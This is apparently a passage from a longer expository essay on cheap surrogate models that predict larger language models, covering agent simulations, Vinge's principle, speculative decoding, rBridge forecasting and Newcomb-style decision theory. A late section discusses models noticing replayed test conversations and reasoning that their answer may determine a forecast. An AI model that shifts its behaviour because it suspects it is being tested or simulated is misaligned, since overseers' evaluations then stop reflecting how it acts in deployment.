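Researchers who simulate groups of agents have a strong reason to use surrogates, since every agent needs a model call at every step. These simulations are also a hard test of surrogates, because each surrogate's choices change what all the others see next.

*How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* studies 17 agents that move around a circle. The target model was GPT-5.4 mini, and the surrogates were statistical models that took only numbers describing the other agents' positions as input. The researchers fitted one surrogate for each of the three forms in which GPT-5.4 mini received the positions: a short numerical summary and two histograms with different labels.

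Each description needed its own surrogate because the wording affected the choices. The two histograms contained the same numbers, but switching between them shifted an average of 29% of the probability to different actions, compared with only 9% when the same description was repeated. A surrogate that takes only the positions as input can't account for this unless it is fitted to one description at a time.

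All three surrogates passed a test on held-out positions constructed by the researchers. The researchers then checked whether the training data covered the positions that arise when agents interact. Both histogram surrogates failed this check, so the researchers dropped them. For one of them, only 5% of the positions had adequate coverage, mostly because the language model had responded inconsistently to positions that the surrogate represented similarly.

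The surrogate for the numerical summary had enough coverage, but it was the one that wrongly predicted "stay" when agents interacted. On 30 positions from interacting groups, it gave "stay" an average probability of 13%, though the language model never stayed. It treated these positions too much like the perfectly balanced ones in its training data, where the language model does stay. The revised version first checks whether the others are almost perfectly balanced and uses a different predictor if they are. This lowered the average probability of "stay" to 3%.

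The researchers then froze both versions and compared them with 44 new runs of the language model, each with 9 or 17 agents. The revised surrogate's error in the share of agents that stayed was 6.1 points lower on average. Its error in how closely the group ended up aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.013, and some outcomes did not improve. Predicting single choices better can therefore do little to improve forecasts of the group's behavior.

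### Replacing the model for a billion agents

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) used surrogates on a far larger scale. Its agents have profiles based on a worldwide survey, and they agree with, disagree with or are neutral toward a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". Well-connected agents try to persuade others, and a language model decides whether the listener's opinion changes. Using the language model for a billion agents would be too expensive, so a small neural network trained on the language model's decisions makes most of the decisions instead.

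The researchers trained five kinds of surrogate on the same decisions. On the unemployment statement, all five had similar F1 scores, between 0.75 and 0.77. F1 combines the share of cases that a predictor finds with the share of its predictions that are right, and its maximum is 1.

The surrogates differed much more in how often opinions changed overall. The small neural network's rate of change differed from the language model's by 8.6 percentage points, while the rate for the simplest surrogate, a linear model, differed by 19.4 points. Errors on single decisions cancel out in the overall rate only if they go in both directions. A surrogate that mostly errs toward "no change" can have the same F1 as one with balanced errors and still produce a society in which opinions change too rarely.

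Even two versions of the same surrogate, from different stages of training, can differ in this way. On a statement about building a city on Mars, the version with the best F1 (0.843) missed the rate of opinion change by 7.1 points. A version from three training rounds later had an F1 of 0.835 and missed by 2.5 points. These gaps are large, since agents in related runs on this topic changed their opinion in only about 22% of interactions. Guan and colleagues recommend first choosing a few versions with high F1, then taking the one whose overall rates are closest to the language model's.

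In a test of whole runs, the surrogate made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions in a network of 10,000 agents. The opinion curves kept the same general shape and turned at nearly the same points. This is encouraging for questions about the direction of a trend, but the test network was 100,000 times smaller than the full one.

In five full-scale runs with a billion agents and different random seeds, the share of agents holding each opinion varied by less than 0.01% of its average. But all five runs used the same surrogate, so they would have shared any bias it had.

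## Can a weaker predictor forecast a stronger model?

Most of the surrogates researchers have tried are much less capable than their targets. For example, the small network that replaced a language model for most of the decisions of a billion simulated agents can't write a sentence. An old argument about chess implies that a predictor like this must fail somewhere.

### The chess argument

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of them. *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment and mathematics, generalizes this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

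The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't write out a plan too clever for the author to think of.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares applied the idea to AI systems that design their own successors. In their abstract, published in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that such a system has to reason abstractly about a smarter successor, because a system that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. They add that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximizer doesn't reflect this.

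The argument is valid, but a weaker predictor can still be right most of the time. Suppose an imitator always makes the move it predicts for Deep Blue, and loses a 40-move game that Deep Blue would have won. At least one prediction must have been wrong, or the imitator would have made the same moves as Deep Blue and won. The other 39 could all have been right, for an accuracy of 97.5%.

For questions with right answers, the limit can be much lower. If the target answers 90% of them correctly and only 50% of the surrogate's predictions are right answers, the two can agree on at most 60% of the questions. More training on the target's answers raises this limit only if it also makes the surrogate better at the subject.

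A predictor needs to be capable only at the task being predicted. A surrogate for a bargaining bot has to bargain like the bot, but it doesn't need to write software or prove theorems as well as the model behind the bot. A small model may well be good enough at one narrow task.

The principle also assumes a limit on computation. In Arbital's version, the programmer of a superhuman chess program can't predict its moves "without machine aid". A reader notes on the page that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, though this would take far too long. The chess argument therefore rules out perfect prediction only by someone who can't do the equivalent of the target's work, and a cheap surrogate is supposed to avoid doing that work.

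### What the argument leaves open

A weak chess player can predict who will win a game without being able to predict the winner's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines guessing the moves of Kasparov and of a lesser grandmaster. A weak player can only guess the best move they can find, so they would make the same guess for both, but they still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor to an unfamiliar city can't predict which way a friend driving them to the airport will turn at each intersection, but can predict that they will get there.

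Some readers thought this was less remarkable than Yudkowsky suggested. One pointed out that a thermostat's setting predicts a room's temperature, even if nobody can predict when the heating will switch on. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* includes the objection that we can predict that about half of a large number of coin flips will be heads, although each flip is unpredictable and a coin has no intelligence.

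We can predict the share of heads because chance variations cancel out, which also helps us forecast how often a model misbehaves. We can predict that the driver will reach the airport because they will take another road if one is closed. This kind of forecast requires knowing where the driver wants to go and that the driver is competent, so it is less useful for an agent that might fail or whose goal is unclear.

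Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that predictions of single moves can miss how good a player is. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities a forecaster assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will probably lose. A move that seemed unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the move probably has a strength the forecaster missed.

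A surrogate that replaces its target for a whole run could, like RandomBlue, give well-calibrated probabilities at every step and still do much worse than the target overall.

A system's dispositions can also be easier to predict than its individual moves. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, even when they couldn't predict its next move. Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt in RefusalBench, and predicting those refusals takes much less knowledge of protein design than answering the prompts would.

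Many single steps are also easy to predict. When one chess player takes the other's queen, a beginner can often predict the recapture. In Ye and colleagues' chess games, one of the speculator's three guesses was right about half the time. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where the predictor may already know the best play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a more intelligent player can't find better moves than a careful child can.

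Finally, the weak player who guesses Kasparov's moves has no record of how Kasparov plays. *Vingean agency* describes an observer, Bob, who believes that Alice knows everything he knows and more. Bob can predict her only by asking what he would do to achieve her goals. She becomes predictable if he learns enough or can calculate more. The post describes a spectrum from an Alice who knows everything Bob knows to one so simple that he can predict her completely.

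A record of a stronger model's past choices can help a weaker model predict it without making the weaker model any smarter, which is how a trained surrogate works. Similarly, someone who has seen a thousand of Kasparov's games can predict many of his opening moves without understanding why they are good.

Being more capable than the target doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI less competent than a human could still surprise people if it searched options that humans find hard to consider.

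### A target that does the opposite

Another argument says that a predictor must fail if the target can work out the prediction. Suppose a bot A runs the predictor P on itself before it decides about an offer, and then does the opposite:

$$A = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } P \text{ predicts that } A \text{ accepts} \\ \text{accept} & \text{if } P \text{ predicts that } A \text{ rejects} \end{cases}$$

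Whatever P predicts will be wrong. P can't avoid this by simulating the bot in full, because the simulated bot would run P, which would simulate the bot again, and so on forever.

A surrogate that needs less compute is more vulnerable to this, because the target can run it more easily. But the target still needs access to the surrogate, unless someone tells it the prediction. An agent that can use a computer could run a surrogate whose weights are public, but a model that answers one question through an API can't run another company's private surrogate.

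The target must also have a reason to prove the prediction wrong. A seller's bot might have one if buyers were using predictions of its lowest acceptable price against it. Most targets don't, and a problem from decision theory shows that a powerful agent can know the prediction and still act as predicted.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

The problem is a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or take both it and a second box that contains $1,000 (two-boxing). The predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

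Gary Drescher proposed Agent Simulates Predictor in April 2010. In his comments on the forum LessWrong, he credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Vladimir Slepnev published the problem in 2011, in the first post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page.

The agent in this problem has much more computing power than the predictor and can simulate it completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail and relies on a general understanding of how it makes decisions. The problem then unfolds as follows:

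1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what it predicted.
2. The agent now treats the content of the opaque box as a fixed fact. Whatever that content is, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating it. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and received $1 million.

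The weaker predictor therefore predicts the stronger agent correctly. The agent could prove the prediction wrong by taking only the opaque box, but that box is empty, so it would get nothing. The agent's extra computing power made it easier to predict, because the predictor only had to know that the agent would learn the prediction and then take the extra $1,000.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions in which both sides reason by searching for mathematical proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and the other uses ZFC, a stronger set of axioms for set theory. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

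| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor searches | all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to a length limit |
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | all proofs in PA |
| Prediction | one-boxing (correct) | two-boxing (correct) |
| Agent receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor will be right without repeating the predictor's long search. It can then prove that one-boxing leads to $1 million, so it one-boxes. When the agent instead has more computing power, it can work out what the prediction is, but it has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The predictor can find a short proof that the agent will take both boxes whatever the prediction is.

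*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* proves the same two results for much more powerful idealized machines. The outcome therefore depends on which side has more computing power and which has the stronger axioms, not on the absolute amount of computing power.

People disagree about whether the losing agent makes a mistake. A commenter on the formal versions noted that this agent's axioms can't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so two-boxing is arguably right. Others have tried to design an agent that settles on one box before it has thought long enough to simulate the predictor. Drescher responded with a harder variant, in which the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a full simulation of the predictor before naming its choice. Another commenter, Alex Mennen, suggested that the agent could commit to one-boxing internally and then complete the simulation,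 but agreed that this would require changing his algorithm.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a simpler game, by Slepnev, in which a weaker player can also predict a stronger one. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. If the human writes 9, the agent foresees this, and its best reply is 1. The human can predict that reply by subtracting 9 from 10, and gets nine times as much as the agent.

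In both problems, the weaker predictor needs to know how the stronger agent makes decisions, and the stronger agent must be able to simulate the predictor. A surrogate trained on a language model's past choices usually has only statistical information about how the model decides, and the model usually can't simulate the surrogate. These problems show that a weaker predictor can sometimes succeed against a much stronger agent, but not how often a trained surrogate will.

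### Drafting tokens for a larger model

Speculative decoding, a method for generating text faster, relies on a small model to predict a larger one's output. A language model generates tokens one at a time, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them in order.

Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the large model gives to it. The large model accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The expected acceptance rate at one position is then the overlap of the two distributions:

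$$\alpha = \sum_x q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)$$

After a rejection, the system picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference. This makes the probabilities of the final text exactly those of the large model. Suppose there are three possible next words:

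| Next word | Large model (p) | Draft model (q) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "accept" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "reject" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "wait" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.8, so the large model accepts the draft 80% of the time. But if each model sampled a word independently, the two words would match only 44% of the time. A predictor that always chose the large model's most likely word would be right 70% of the time, which is the noise ceiling.

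The acceptance rate can exceed the noise ceiling because the large model often accepts the draft model's randomly sampled token instead of sampling its own and comparing the two. If the two models had identical probabilities, the large model would accept every proposed token, even though two independent runs would often differ. The acceptance rate therefore measures agreement only if both models always choose their most probable token.

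The number of tokens produced per check follows from α. Suppose that α is 0.8 at every position and that the draft model proposes four tokens. The large model accepts the first with probability 0.8, the first two with probability 0.64, the first three with probability 0.512 and all four with probability 0.41. That makes 2.36 accepted tokens on average. The large model also adds one of its own, either a correction or the next token after a fully accepted draft. In general, k drafted tokens yield an average of

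$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens per check, or about 3.4 in this example. Doubling the draft to eight tokens would raise this only to 4.3, and no draft, however long, could yield more than 5, because everything after the first rejected token is thrown away.

This is much easier than predicting a whole answer, because the large model corrects the text after every miss. The draft model's errors therefore don't compound as they would if it wrote the answer alone.

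The average also weights all tokens equally. A draft model could match 99 tokens of a polite reply and miss the one that determines whether the reply accepts an offer. Its 99% agreement would mostly reflect grammar and stock phrases, which a weaker model could predict even if the chess argument holds. To test whether the draft model can predict a choice, one would have to measure agreement on the deciding token alone, without showing the draft model the target's preceding reasoning.

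### Forecasting a larger model's test scores

Small models can also help forecast how well a larger model will do on a test. Developers want such forecasts because training a large model on the wrong data is expensive. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduced rBridge, a method that uses proxy models with at most 1 billion parameters.

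Small models do so badly on reasoning tests that their scores are mostly noise, which makes them a poor guide to how a larger model will score on the same test. On MATH500, a set of math problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy even tended to fall as it trained on more data, while larger models improved steadily.

Koh and colleagues instead measured how probable the small model finds a good solution. A frontier model writes out its reasoning for each problem, which costs less than $10 per benchmark. The proxy reads this reasoning and gets a penalty for each token i that it finds improbable:

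$$\text{penalty}_i = -\log P_{\text{proxy}}(i) \times w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is higher for tokens the frontier model was confident about. The researchers then fitted a curve that converts the proxy's average penalty into the larger model's accuracy. The proxy and the larger model had trained on the same data, and each point on the curve compares them after the same amount of training, from 250 billion to 3,750 billion tokens.

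The table shows averages over six tests for the two plain models and four for the fine-tuned one. R² measures how well the curve fits the points used to draw it, and the error is the average miss on points left out of the fit.

| Larger model | Proxy's accuracy: R² | Proxy's accuracy: error | rBridge: R² | rBridge: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | 0.30 | 3.7 points | 0.87 | 1.4 points |
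| 13 billion, after fine-tuning | 0.33 | 4.4 points | 0.85 | 1.3 points |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.31 | 19.8 points | 0.83 | 1.5 points |

Most of the improvement came from using the frontier model's reasoning. Without the weights, the plain 13-billion-parameter model's error was 1.5 points instead of 1.4.

These errors are small, but fitting the curve requires training and testing the larger model first. Koh and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve using one training dataset and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The forecast for GSM8K was 8.2%, and the actual score was 8.3%. For a test of common sense, the forecast was 54.3% and the actual score 44.6%. The forecasts correctly identified the better of the two datasets on all five tests.

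rBridge forecasts the larger model's total score. It doesn't predict which problems the model will solve, let alone which wrong answers it will give. Because it forecasts ability, it also doesn't predict whether a model will refuse a request or accept an offer.

An outsider would have trouble applying the method to a closed frontier model, whose training data and intermediate versions are private. The larger models in the experiments were also weak by 2026 standards, as the 8.3% score on grade-school math shows.

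### Capability, knowledge and similarity

A small surrogate may differ from its target in capability and in how it works, and it may know more or less about the target's past behavior. Experiments rarely vary just one of these factors, but some come close.

Knowing more about the target helps a predictor. Shapira and colleagues' predictor, which uses small Observers, improved as it received more of the target's earlier bargaining games, even though it became no more capable and no more similar to the target.

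Greater capability seems to help less, at least for choices between two options. Sun and colleagues' copies of judges improved little on such choices beyond 4 billion parameters. GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B less well than Llama predicted itself, so neither general ability nor a large record was enough in that case.

Similarity between the models may explain that failure, since Li and colleagues found that a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B described that model's internal features better than a much larger model did. That task involved reading activations, so it is only indirect evidence about predicting choices. Llama 2 7B also helped choose which inputs to test Llama 2 70B on, but that experiment didn't compare it with an equally small model from another family.

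How much each gap matters probably depends on the choice. If the choice depends mostly on visible features, such as the price and the number of rounds left, a record of past choices can make up for a large gap in capability. If it depends on arbitrary details, such as which animal a model names first, a close relative of the target has the advantage. The chess argument matters most when the target has to work out a right answer that the surrogate can't find.

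Many real tasks mix simple choices with ones that require more reasoning. A purchasing agent might reject most bad offers for obvious reasons but accept a complicated one only after calculating taxes, delivery times and resale value. A small surrogate could predict the rejections but miss the complicated deal. None of these experiments kept the record of past choices fixed while making the reasoning behind each choice harder, so they don't show how quickly a small surrogate's accuracy would fall.

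## How accurate a predictor must be to matter to the agent it predicts

A prediction can affect the agent it is about. If a buyer's surrogate predicts that a seller's bot will hold out for more, the buyer may raise its offer before the bot answers. Whether the bot should take this into account when it chooses is a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

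The standard Newcomb problem has the same boxes as Agent Simulates Predictor. Taking both boxes adds a guaranteed $1,000, but the opaque box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. But in the standard problem the agent can't work out the prediction, because it knows only the rules and the predictor's track record.

Three theories give different advice:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome.
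- Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that would cause the best outcome.
- Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends the best output for the agent's decision procedure, taking into account everything else that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed this theory.

All three theories can use the same comparison. Let D be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent one-boxes, minus the probability that it is full if the agent two-boxes. One-boxing gives up $1,000 and gains D × $1 million on average, so it is better when D is above 0.001. The theories differ on how to calculate D. Under CDT, D is zero because the choice can't change what is already in the box, so the agent should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

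### The threshold for EDT

EDT calculates D from conditional probabilities. Let a be the probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, given that the agent one-boxes, and b the probability that it predicted two-boxing, given that the agent two-boxes. The expected payoffs are

$$V_{\text{one}} = a \times 1{,}000{,}000 \qquad\qquad V_{\text{both}} = (1-b) \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000$$

One-boxing is therefore better when

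$$(a + b - 1) \times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000$$

The term a + b − 1 is Youden's J, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it must exceed 0.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, it must be right more than 50.05% of the time.

| Predictor | a | b | J | Expected payoff, one box | Expected payoff, both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts one-boxing; 95% of agents one-box | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
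| Right 51% of the time for either choice | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.02 | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| Right 90% of the time for either choice | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Right for 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $200,000 | $101,000 |

According to EDT, a predictor barely better than a coin flip can give the agent a reason to one-box, while the predictor that always makes the same prediction gives none, even though it is right 95% of the time. The last row comes from *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026). Neal doubts that supporters of EDT would really leave $1,000 behind for a box that is empty 80% of the time. Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal expects that many people would take just one.

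Existing surrogates easily exceed the threshold on other choices. Sun and colleagues' copies of GPT-5.4, for example, had a J of roughly 0.52 for choices between two answers. People's choices of boxes may be predictable too. In an experiment Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice. The program didn't exist, but the psychologists later found a simple rule, based on answers to earlier questions, that would have been right for 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. That gives a J of 0.41, which is probably too high because the psychologists chose the rule using the same 40 people.

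The threshold is so low because the prize is a thousand times as large as the sum the agent gives up. In general, J must exceed the ratio of the smaller sum to the larger one. Suppose a buyer raises its offer by $500 when its surrogate predicts that the seller's bot will hold out, and holding out costs the bot $100 in delays. The bot then has a reason to hold out only if J exceeds 0.2, as it would with a surrogate whose J is 0.52.

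### What a surrogate's accuracy means for a single choice

A surrogate's J across many prompts can be high even though its J on each prompt is zero. Suppose a deterministic surrogate reads only the prompt, and the target picks its answer partly at random. On any one prompt, the surrogate makes the same prediction whatever the target samples. J is therefore zero on that prompt, with a = 1 and b = 0 if the surrogate predicts one-boxing, or a = 0 and b = 1 if it predicts two-boxing.

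Randomizing the surrogate's picks doesn't help if they are independent of the target's. Even a second run of the target has a J of zero on a single prompt, because its random picks are independent of the first run's.

A positive J comes from differences between prompts. Let p be the target's probability of one-boxing on a prompt, s the surrogate's probability of predicting one-boxing there, and μ the average of p over all prompts. If the two models' random picks are independent, then

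$$J = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

On a single prompt, s and p don't vary, so their covariance is zero.

Neal gives an example with people instead of prompts. Half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. It is right 80% of the time and has a J of 0.6. But someone who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can work out that the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes would then bring an extra $1,000 and would no longer be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

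The same thing happens in a story Neal takes from other philosophers, in which an oracle on a game show predicts choices with 99% accuracy. A contestant mentions that the oracle asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, as nearly all of them do, and finds the opaque box empty. The story is meant to make fun of her, but Neal points out that she could have known the box was empty before she chose, so taking both was right even according to EDT.

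What the agent knows therefore matters, because EDT uses the agent's own probabilities. An agent that doesn't know the surrogate's prediction may still learn something about it from its own choice. Neal worked through an example in which a predictor sorts people into two categories and is right 70% of the time. A participant who knows their category, but not how its members usually choose, should still put the predictor's accuracy at 70% if the categories are equally large. If the categories contain 80% and 20% of people, the estimate should be about 72% for someone in the larger category and 63% for someone in the smaller. All of these estimates are far above 50.05%.

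A language model is usually in a similar position. It has access to its prompt, but not to what a surrogate would predict from that prompt or exactly how often it would choose each option itself. Given the model's information, J can therefore be well above zero on a prompt where it would be zero for an observer who had both facts.

### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

A surrogate's prediction depends on the target's policy, meaning how often the target makes each choice in each kind of situation, because the surrogate learned that policy from the target's past choices. A target with a different policy would have produced different training data and so, probably, a different prediction. The prediction doesn't depend on which choice the target happens to sample this time.

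Suppose an agent can choose its probability p of one-boxing before anyone collects the data. If s(p) is the probability that the resulting surrogate predicts one-boxing, the policy's expected payoff is

$$V(p) = 1{,}000{,}000 \times s(p) + 1{,}000 \times (1-p)$$

The best policy depends on how the surrogate turns past choices into a prediction. If it predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, each percentage point of one-boxing brings $10,000 and costs $10, so the agent should always one-box. But if the surrogate always predicts the more common choice, which maximizes its accuracy, the agent needs to one-box only slightly more than half the time. One-boxing 51% of the time would bring $1,000,490 on average, $490 more than always one-boxing. Nozick ruled this out by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomizes, a restriction that Neal considers unmotivated.

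CDT can also recommend a one-boxing policy if the agent adopts it before the predictor makes its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to one-box at that point, because this would cause the box to be full. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, suggests judging acts and agents separately by their effects. It can then be best to be the kind of agent that one-boxes, even though two-boxing is the better act once the boxes' contents are fixed.

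For a language model, the developer largely chooses the policy through training. Standard training methods may not find the best policy, because they assume that the environment responds to an agent's actions and not to its policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learning agent that doesn't make this assumption and chooses whatever has the best worst-case result. The agent found the best strategy in simple versions of Newcomb's problem.

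Once a surrogate has been trained, a change in the target's policy doesn't affect the surrogate's predictions until the surrogate is retrained. Newcomb's problem usually excludes repeated play, but a language model may face the same kind of choice thousands of times, and someone may train next month's surrogate on today's choices. One-boxing today can then cause later boxes to contain more money, which is a reason to one-box even under causal decision theory (CDT).

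### Might the agent be the simulation?

Neal defends CDT but argues that it recommends one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor. He first published the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had described the same idea independently in a blog post in 2005. The argument has four steps:

1. To be right 99.99% of the time about people, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail.
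2. If such a simulation is conscious, it has the same experience of choosing as the real person. Someone who is choosing therefore can't tell whether they are the person or the simulation.
3. The real person loses $1,000 by one-boxing. If the simulation one-boxes, this causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real person's box.
4. If each possibility has a probability of one half, the expected causal effect of one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

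With these payoffs, one-boxing is better if the chance of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001. The argument assumes that the simulation cares how much money the real person gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care, since it is never sure that it isn't the real person.

The argument doesn't apply when the predictor doesn't simulate anything like the agent. TabPFN, for example, predicts a bargaining bot's decision from rows in a table. That calculation involves no deliberation about whether to take one box or two, so an agent that is deliberating about it can rule out being the calculation. Neal concludes that people should take both boxes when a predictor works from statistics about categories.

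A distilled copy that writes out its own reasoning about the boxes is a harder case, because it might reason much as the target does even though it has different weights and sometimes reaches a different answer. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation of a person that is good enough to be mistaken for the person but only 70% accurate. Small language models that imitate larger ones might come closer to this than any simulation people could build of a human being.

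Software is much easier to simulate exactly than a person is. Neal notes that a predictor could copy a digital agent, run the copy in the same artificial environment on a faster computer, and predict the choice perfectly. He leaves open whether the right choice for such an agent is the same as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings. OpenAI already runs new models on replayed conversations to forecast how they will behave after release, and GPT-5.2 labeled replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones. A model in that position has some reason to think that its answer determines a forecast. But OpenAI's method runs the same model whose behavior it forecasts, so this reasoning doesn't apply when a cheaper model makes the prediction.

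### The causal reply

Supporters of CDT usually compare Newcomb's problem to a story about smoking. In the story, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because giving it up wouldn't remove the lesion. In the same way, a target's policy causes both its past choices, from which the surrogate learned, and its present choice. Taking one box now wouldn't change the policy the surrogate learned from. An engineer who could see the surrogate's logged prediction would advise the target to take both boxes, whatever the prediction was.

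The standard objection to two-boxing is "Why ain'cha rich?" Most one-boxers leave with $1 million and most two-boxers with $1,000, so it seems odd to call two-boxing the rational choice. Supporters of causal decision theory (CDT) reply that the problem rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards the choice regardless of how the agent reasons, and that any agent could get the $1 million by predictably taking one box.

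Neal tries to weaken the objection with a version in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everyone, based on which choice is more common. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice it is. Someone who considers themselves typical and takes one box should then be 80% confident that most people do the same, and therefore that the opaque box is full. If they take both boxes, they should be 80% confident that it is empty. From their point of view J is 0.6, and EDT recommends one-boxing. But either everyone's opaque box is full or everyone's is empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

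This predictor is a base-rate guesser like the one in the first row of the table above, except that the participants don't know which choice it predicts. If they knew, EDT would recommend two-boxing whichever choice it was. Neal thinks it makes no sense to one-box merely because one doesn't know. In reply to a similar argument, the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has said that the agent faces a different problem after getting the information, because its choice is no longer evidence about the box. He sees nothing wrong with making different choices in different problems.

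### The screening-off reply

Some defenders of EDT argue that, properly applied, it agrees with CDT in the smoking story. The lesion causes smoking by producing a desire to smoke, and a person can notice this desire, or "tickle", before deciding. The desire is already evidence that they will get cancer, and once they have noticed it, smoking adds no further evidence, because the desire screens off the choice from the cancer. If an agent can similarly detect the inclination that the predictor relied on, its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

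This defense requires almost complete self-knowledge when the threshold is as low as 0.001. Suppose a surrogate predicts one-boxing for models that one-box 90% of the time and two-boxing for models that one-box 10% of the time. Suppose also that a model is 99% sure it belongs to the first group. It should be 99.9% confident that the box is full if it one-boxes and 91.7% confident if it two-boxes. The difference is about 80 times the threshold. The model would have to be about 99.99% sure of its group before EDT recommended taking both boxes. In Gondil's tests, the best model predicted its own refusals with 95.7% accuracy, so current models probably don't know their own dispositions this well.

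Ahmed's more basic objection is that two agents may deliberate in the same way, but neither can know what it will decide until it finishes deliberating. Noticing an inclination along the way doesn't reveal the result. Neal agrees that a common cause could act through how people decide rather than through their desires, and then there would be no tickle to notice. He still thinks one should smoke and take both boxes in such cases, but for causal reasons.

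### Does a crude predictor share the agent's decision procedure?

FDT recommends smoking in the lesion story but one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good predictor contains a model of the agent, and that the model and the agent are like two calculators working out the same sum. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too, even though neither causes the other's result. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe this as a logical dependence between implementations of the same function. The lesion doesn't calculate what anyone will decide, so FDT ignores its correlation with smoking.

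Yudkowsky and Soares write that when predictors make mistakes or agents are random, the dependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". For FDT, D would then be smaller but could still exceed 0.001.

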